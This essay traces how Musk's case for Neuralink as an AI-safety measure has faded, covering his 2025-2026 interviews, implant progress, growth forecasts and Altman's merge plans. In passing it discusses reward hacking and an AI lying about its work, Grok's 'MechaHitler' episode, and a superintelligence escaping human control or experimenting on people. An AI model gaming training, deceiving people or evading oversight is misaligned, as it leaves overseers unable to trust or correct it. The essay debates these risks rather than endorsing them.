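In August 2024, Musk called Neuralink "an idea that may help" with AI safety. In June 2025, he said superintelligence would arrive well before many people had an implant. He still gives AI as the reason for the company, as he did in court in April 2026. But when people ask him how humanity might survive AI, he now mostly talks about other things.

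### AI Startup School, June 2025

Musk spoke at AI Startup School, a free conference in San Francisco on 16 and 17 June 2025 for 2,000 computer science students and recent graduates, according to Y Combinator's *Join us at AI Startup School*. He told them that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would certainly arrive by the next. He put the chance that it would lead to annihilation at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

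Near the end, the interviewer asked how critical Neuralink was to superintelligence. In a Chinese translation of the talk, Musk replies that it isn't necessary, and that superintelligence will happen before Neuralink reaches any scale. Calling Neuralink unnecessary retreats little from his earlier position, because nobody needed an implant to build AI and Musk had never said otherwise. But his prediction about timing is a large retreat from 2019, when he wanted the interface to arrive before the singularity or soon after, "to minimize the existential risk for humanity", as Inverse quoted him.

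He still saw uses for the implant, which would widen the slow channel between people and computers and, in the long run, might make healthy people more intelligent or let them see infrared and radar. But superintelligence would come long before that, he said, and at least people with a Neuralink might appreciate AI better. An English summary of the talk also uses the word "appreciation", while fedecarg, in *YC's First AI Startup School*, took him to mean that people might understand AI better. Understanding AI would be some help in supervising it, whereas appreciating it is closer to being a spectator. Either is much less than he promised Urban in 2017, which was that the AI would be part of the person.

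Another remark in the talk weakens the original argument more. Musk imagined a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star, and said that even if everyone in it had an IQ of 1,000, human intelligence might still be only a billionth of digital intelligence. If so, improving human brains can't close the gap he worried about in 2016. The only version of the plan that could still work is the one in which the AI itself belongs to the person, and he didn't mention it.

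Musk had also scaled back his hopes of spreading AI widely. He expected five to ten very powerful AIs, perhaps four of them American, and thought this would stop any single one from dominating. That may be better than having only one, but he had earlier wanted the combined will of billions of connected people to decide the future.

### What Neuralink has shown since

The company gave a progress update later that month. According to Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025), users moved cursors, controlled robotic arms and played first-person shooters. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, used his implant to study languages and mathematics. The presentation was impressive, and it focused on what disabled people could do again.

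TradingKey's *Musk Reignites the Brain-Computer Interface Revolution* reported a three-year Neuralink roadmap that ended in 2028 with a "full-brain interface" and deep integration between the brain and AI. "Full-brain" presumably means that surgeons could place the threads in any region. Urban's wizard hat would be in contact with nearly every neuron, whereas Geeks Around Globe's *Neuralink 2025* gives the 2028 target as up to 25,000 channels. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each channel would have to serve some 3.4 million of them.

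In June 2026 Musk promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities", alongside speech, sight and the ability to walk for people who had lost them, according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026). The following month Neuralink released a video of a trial participant using thought to drive and turn an electric wheelchair and adjust its seat. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the business, pointed out that Neuralink was still in clinical validation and had yet to prove safety, stability and effectiveness.

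The demonstration closest to Musk's original idea followed in the autumn. A participant in VOICE, a trial for people who have lost the ability to speak, called up Grok, the AI made by Musk's company xAI, by thought and gave it a task. He also phoned his wife in a synthesised voice and typed in apps without a keyboard, according to Губайловский in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*. Euronews reported in the headline *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) that Neuralink had connected a human brain to Grok.

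That is true in the sense that a keyboard connects a typist's fingers to Grok. The man gave an instruction and a separate program carried it out. For someone who can't speak, this is a big gain, because one instruction to a capable agent can replace a hundred clicks. It also fits the point that better AI needs fewer bits from people. But the connection doesn't make Grok part of him, and sending the request from his cortex doesn't make Grok any safer.

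In 2016, Musk wanted the interface to help keep AI out of the hands of a few people, but in this demonstration his companies supplied both the implant and the AI. A person who can type by thought can presumably use a rival's AI as well, though switching would be harder if a later implant worked with only one company's AI.

### The answers that leave the implant out

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and most of his argument about how AI could turn out well now centers on the company. He made the case at length in early 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the businessman John Collison, in an interview transcribed in Patel's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. They spent about 23 minutes on Grok and alignment, and nobody mentioned a brain implant.

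#### A curious AI

Musk expected AI to exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and human intelligence eventually to make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Given that gap, he said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over such an AI. He thought people could try to give it the right values, and he chose xAI's mission of understanding the universe.

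He thought an AI that wanted to understand the universe would also want intelligence to last and spread, because it can't understand anything if it doesn't exist. It would have to seek the truth, because a deluded AI only thinks it understands. And it would want to see what becomes of humanity, because people are more interesting than rocks. Killing everyone would free up enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much the same, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from people.

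Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe and aren't spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set aside protected zones for them instead. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans too. Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would remind it to.

Musk's chimpanzee comparison is strange reassurance, because he proposed the neural lace in 2016 to keep people from ending up as house cats, and a chimpanzee in a reserve has no more say over its life than a cat. Curiosity is also a poor guarantee of good treatment. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, but they breed them by the million and kill them after the experiment. An AI that wanted to know how humanity develops could keep only a few thousand people, or run trials on them.

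Patel also disputed the link between truth and good behaviour. He argued that someone can be rigorous about physics and still be dangerous, since some excellent physicists worked for the Nazis or the Soviet Union. Musk replied that many of them were trapped in those systems. That may excuse the physicists, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection, because a reluctant engineer can build a rocket that works just as well. Patel then raised reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. An AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk said that "reality is the best verifier", but conceded when pressed that people wanted more from an AI than physical accuracy.

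Grok's behaviour had already departed from the stated mission. Fortune (2025) reported that it called itself "MechaHitler" around the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI presumably didn't intend this, and the plan depends on a company being able to give its AI the values it intends. But one bad episode with a chatbot is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

Musk's best proposal in the interview was for "debuggers" that trace an AI's mistake or attempted deception back to its origin, down to single artificial neurons if necessary. He praised Anthropic's work on this. Such tools would help with any AI, whatever its mission, including the AI layer in Neuralink's plan, because somebody would have to check whether that layer was serving the person it was attached to.

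xAI's theory gives up what Neuralink was supposed to achieve. In 2017 Musk wanted "to avoid AI becoming other". The AI he described to Patel is other. It is vastly more intelligent than people and beyond their control, and it keeps them around because they interest it. He wanted humans to be "along for the ride". (He may count people who have merged with machines among the AIs, in which case the forecast is less bleak than it sounds, but he didn't say so.) He also told Patel that Iain M. Banks's Culture novels were probably the closest thing to a good outcome. In 2016 he had borrowed the neural lace from those books. By 2026 he was relying on the Minds, the benevolent machines that run everything.

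#### Rivals as inspectors

On 23 July 2026, the same day as the wheelchair video, The Economist released an interview with Musk by its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes. According to *Elon Musk on AI*, an English summary by SmokingJoe (2026), Musk said AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten. Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of exploding and killing him, and he said yes. He said all anyone could do was make the bad outcome less likely.

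To do that, he proposed that the leading AI companies review one another's new models for a week or two before release. According to 赵's Chinese transcript, *马斯克最新访谈*, he argued that government officials lack the technical knowledge to judge a frontier model, whereas competitors have it and won't hesitate to say that a rival's release should wait. If a company ignored a serious warning, the government would step in. He also wanted the companies to start meeting every week or two, and thought six months was too long to wait for such a system.

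This is much more practical than merging, and companies could start immediately. The incentive he relies on is also its weakness, because a competitor gains from delaying a rival whether or not the danger is real. Officials would have to decide which complaints to believe, and Musk had just said they weren't equipped for that. Companies that meet every fortnight might also learn to go easy on each other. A review before release wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

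Neither of them mentioned Neuralink. In the transcript, Minton Beddoes does use the saying about joining those you can't beat, which Musk called Neuralink's mission statement in 2020, but here it refers to joining the race to build AI.

In September Musk backed a call for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as Axios later reported. This is slightly at odds with the July interview, where Musk had said that even if there were a stop button, people perhaps shouldn't press it. But slowing down differs from stopping, and he had been asking for regulation since 2014. A slowdown would also improve the implant's chances of arriving in time more than anything else on this list.

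#### The bootloader

In August 2014, Musk tweeted that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. By October 2026, Musk still had concerns about safety, but he was presenting this role as a possible success if it meant that superintelligence spread beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). By that measure, people could succeed without being connected to the superintelligence, so an implant would not contribute to that success. This position is close to the view that Larry Page had put to Musk in 2013, when Musk defended humanity.

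When asked about Neuralink, Musk says it is for AI safety, or at least for keeping up with AI, but when asked about AI safety he talks about truth, competition or slowing down. There were signs of this in 2019, when he answered Lex Fridman's question about escaping harm from AI by calling for a regulator. It would be odd for him to leave the implant out twice if he still thought it was humanity's main protection, though an interview can't cover everything and The Economist's lasted about ten minutes.

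The simplest explanation is that Musk thinks useful implants will arrive after superintelligence. If he expects superintelligence within a few years, it makes sense to work on the AI's values in the meantime.

### Would it arrive in time?

In April 2017 Musk wanted people to be able to merge with superintelligence before it got "too far". He estimated then that people without disabilities could be using some kind of implant between April 2025 and April 2027. Most of that period has passed. Contrary Research reported in November 2025 that Neuralink had tested the implant in people with paralysis, in an early feasibility study that comes before the larger trial regulators require for approval. The company planned to enhance healthy people later.

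The essay calculated that recording a million neurons was 80 years away at the historical pace and 16 years away at the pace of computer chips. That calculation also needs updating. According to Summify, Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 channels, with designs of 16,000 or more to come. Getting from 1,000 to a million takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 doublings.

Electrodes are a safer measure of progress than neurons, because the electrode behind a channel may pick up several cells or none. Going from about 200 electrodes in 2017 to 1,000 is 2.3 doublings in about nine and a half years, or one every 4.1 years. Neuralink's roadmap was far more ambitious, since going from 1,000 channels in mid-2025 to 25,000 by the end of 2028 requires a doubling about every nine months.

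| Pace | Time per doubling | A million channels by about |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record for recorded neurons | 7.4 years | 2100 |
| Implanted electrodes since 2017 | 4.1 years | 2068 |
| Computer chips | 18 months | 2041 |
| Neuralink's 2025 roadmap, if the pace continued after 2028 | 9 months | 2032 |

Musk set the condition, so his own forecasts are the fair ones to compare with these dates. In June 2025, he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026. His later forecast of about 2031 is for AI that exceeds all humans combined, which is a higher bar, so he hasn't necessarily become more cautious. Only the company's roadmap comes close, and it would be a year late even if every step went to plan. If Neuralink progressed at the pace of chips, it would reach the million five years after Musk expects people to have lost control.

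Musk also wanted billions of people to have the device. TradingKey counted seven patients at the end of June 2025. A year later there were 26, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026). Reaching a billion would take about 25 more doublings. If the number of patients kept multiplying as it did in that year, this would take about 13 years, until 2039. But there were already 21 patients in January 2026, and at the slower pace of the next five months it would take about 34 years. These numbers are too small for a reliable forecast, and a trial's growth depends on regulators, while a product's depends on demand. Still, it would take a remarkable product to reach a billion people in less than 13 years.

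AI might change all of these curves, which is a good reason to distrust them. Max Hodak told Nuwer in June 2026 that much of what had been inconceivable a few years earlier was now producing accelerating progress across medicine. An AI better than any human engineer could presumably design a better implant, and a robot could fit it. But Hodak also complained that regulation adds years between finding good evidence that something is worth trying and giving it to the first patient. Designing an implant faster also doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow people for years.

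Even if AI does solve the problem soon after superintelligence arrives, people will get whole-brain interfaces only if the superintelligence is willing to build them or let people do so. A superintelligence willing to do that already cares about what people want, and people will have come through the dangerous period without the implant. The hedge would therefore be available only when nobody needed it, so Musk's concession that the interface could come "not long after" the singularity weakens his case for Neuralink more than he seems to have noticed.

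That leaves slowing AI down, and closing a gap of 10 or 15 years would take a very long slowdown. Musk may also have widened the gap himself. He told Minton Beddoes that founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google had unintentionally sped up AI. OpenAI and the interface were supposed to work together, but OpenAI left less time to develop the interface.

### Others who want to merge

Sam Altman took up the idea not long after Musk. In *The Merge*, a blog post of December 2017, he argued that people had already begun merging with machines, because phones direct what they do and social media determines how they feel. The merger might eventually involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone might become close friends with a chatbot. He thought some kind of merger was probably the best case, since two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Without one, people might give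 rise to digital intelligence and then fade away.

Altman shared Musk's fear of a separate AI, but he didn't think the answer had to be an implant. Musk saw bandwidth as the obstacle, while Altman was concerned with the conflict between humans and AI, which a faster connection wouldn't necessarily settle. Altman's version of merging is easier to achieve but less ambitious. If befriending a chatbot counts, a great many people have already merged, and it is hard to see how that protects them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, agrees with Altman that the process is under way but regards it as a warning, because people are getting used to a push to digitise everything, including themselves.

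Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that announced its funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of wires in brain tissue. OpenAI explained its investment by saying that brain interfaces would give people a natural way to interact with AI. That reason for building a product would hold even if AI posed no danger. Avoiding open brain surgery would greatly increase the number of users. However, molecules spread slowly in all directions, bone distorts ultrasound, and it is unclear how such a device could follow individual neurons.

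Popular writers now treat the two men's plans as one. In *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, Komando (2026) groups them with the investor Peter Thiel and complains that "nobody asked you". The complaint about consent is fair, but grouping the men together obscures the difference between wanting an implant as a defence against AI and wanting one as a better way to use a chatbot.

Hodak fits only loosely in this group. He has defended Musk's worry about AI, but in June 2026 he described his field to Nuwer as learning about "engineering brains, both biological and synthetic". He treated AI as a tool for that work, whereas Musk saw it as the reason to do the work.

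The journalist Ashlee Vance gave the idea its most prominent recent treatment in *The Merge*, a LIFE cover story of November 2026. He describes the merge as the moment when human and artificial intelligence "become one", and presents Arbaugh as the start of it. Vance wrote a biography of Musk in 2015 and has visited Neuralink dozens of times since 2018, partly to film a documentary. He admits that he doesn't know how fast any of this will go, but he is less careful about what has happened so far. Other people reach AI through chat windows, he writes, while Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh has a set of electrodes and a decoder for moving a cursor, which is not the kind of AI that people reach through chat windows.

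Arbaugh had never heard of Neuralink until a friend called to tell him about the trial. He wanted to play video games again, to stop feeling that he only took from his family, and to help people in his position. These reasons had little to do with surviving superintelligence, though he did love the idea of becoming a cyborg. He worried most about how much it would hurt his mother if the operation went wrong.
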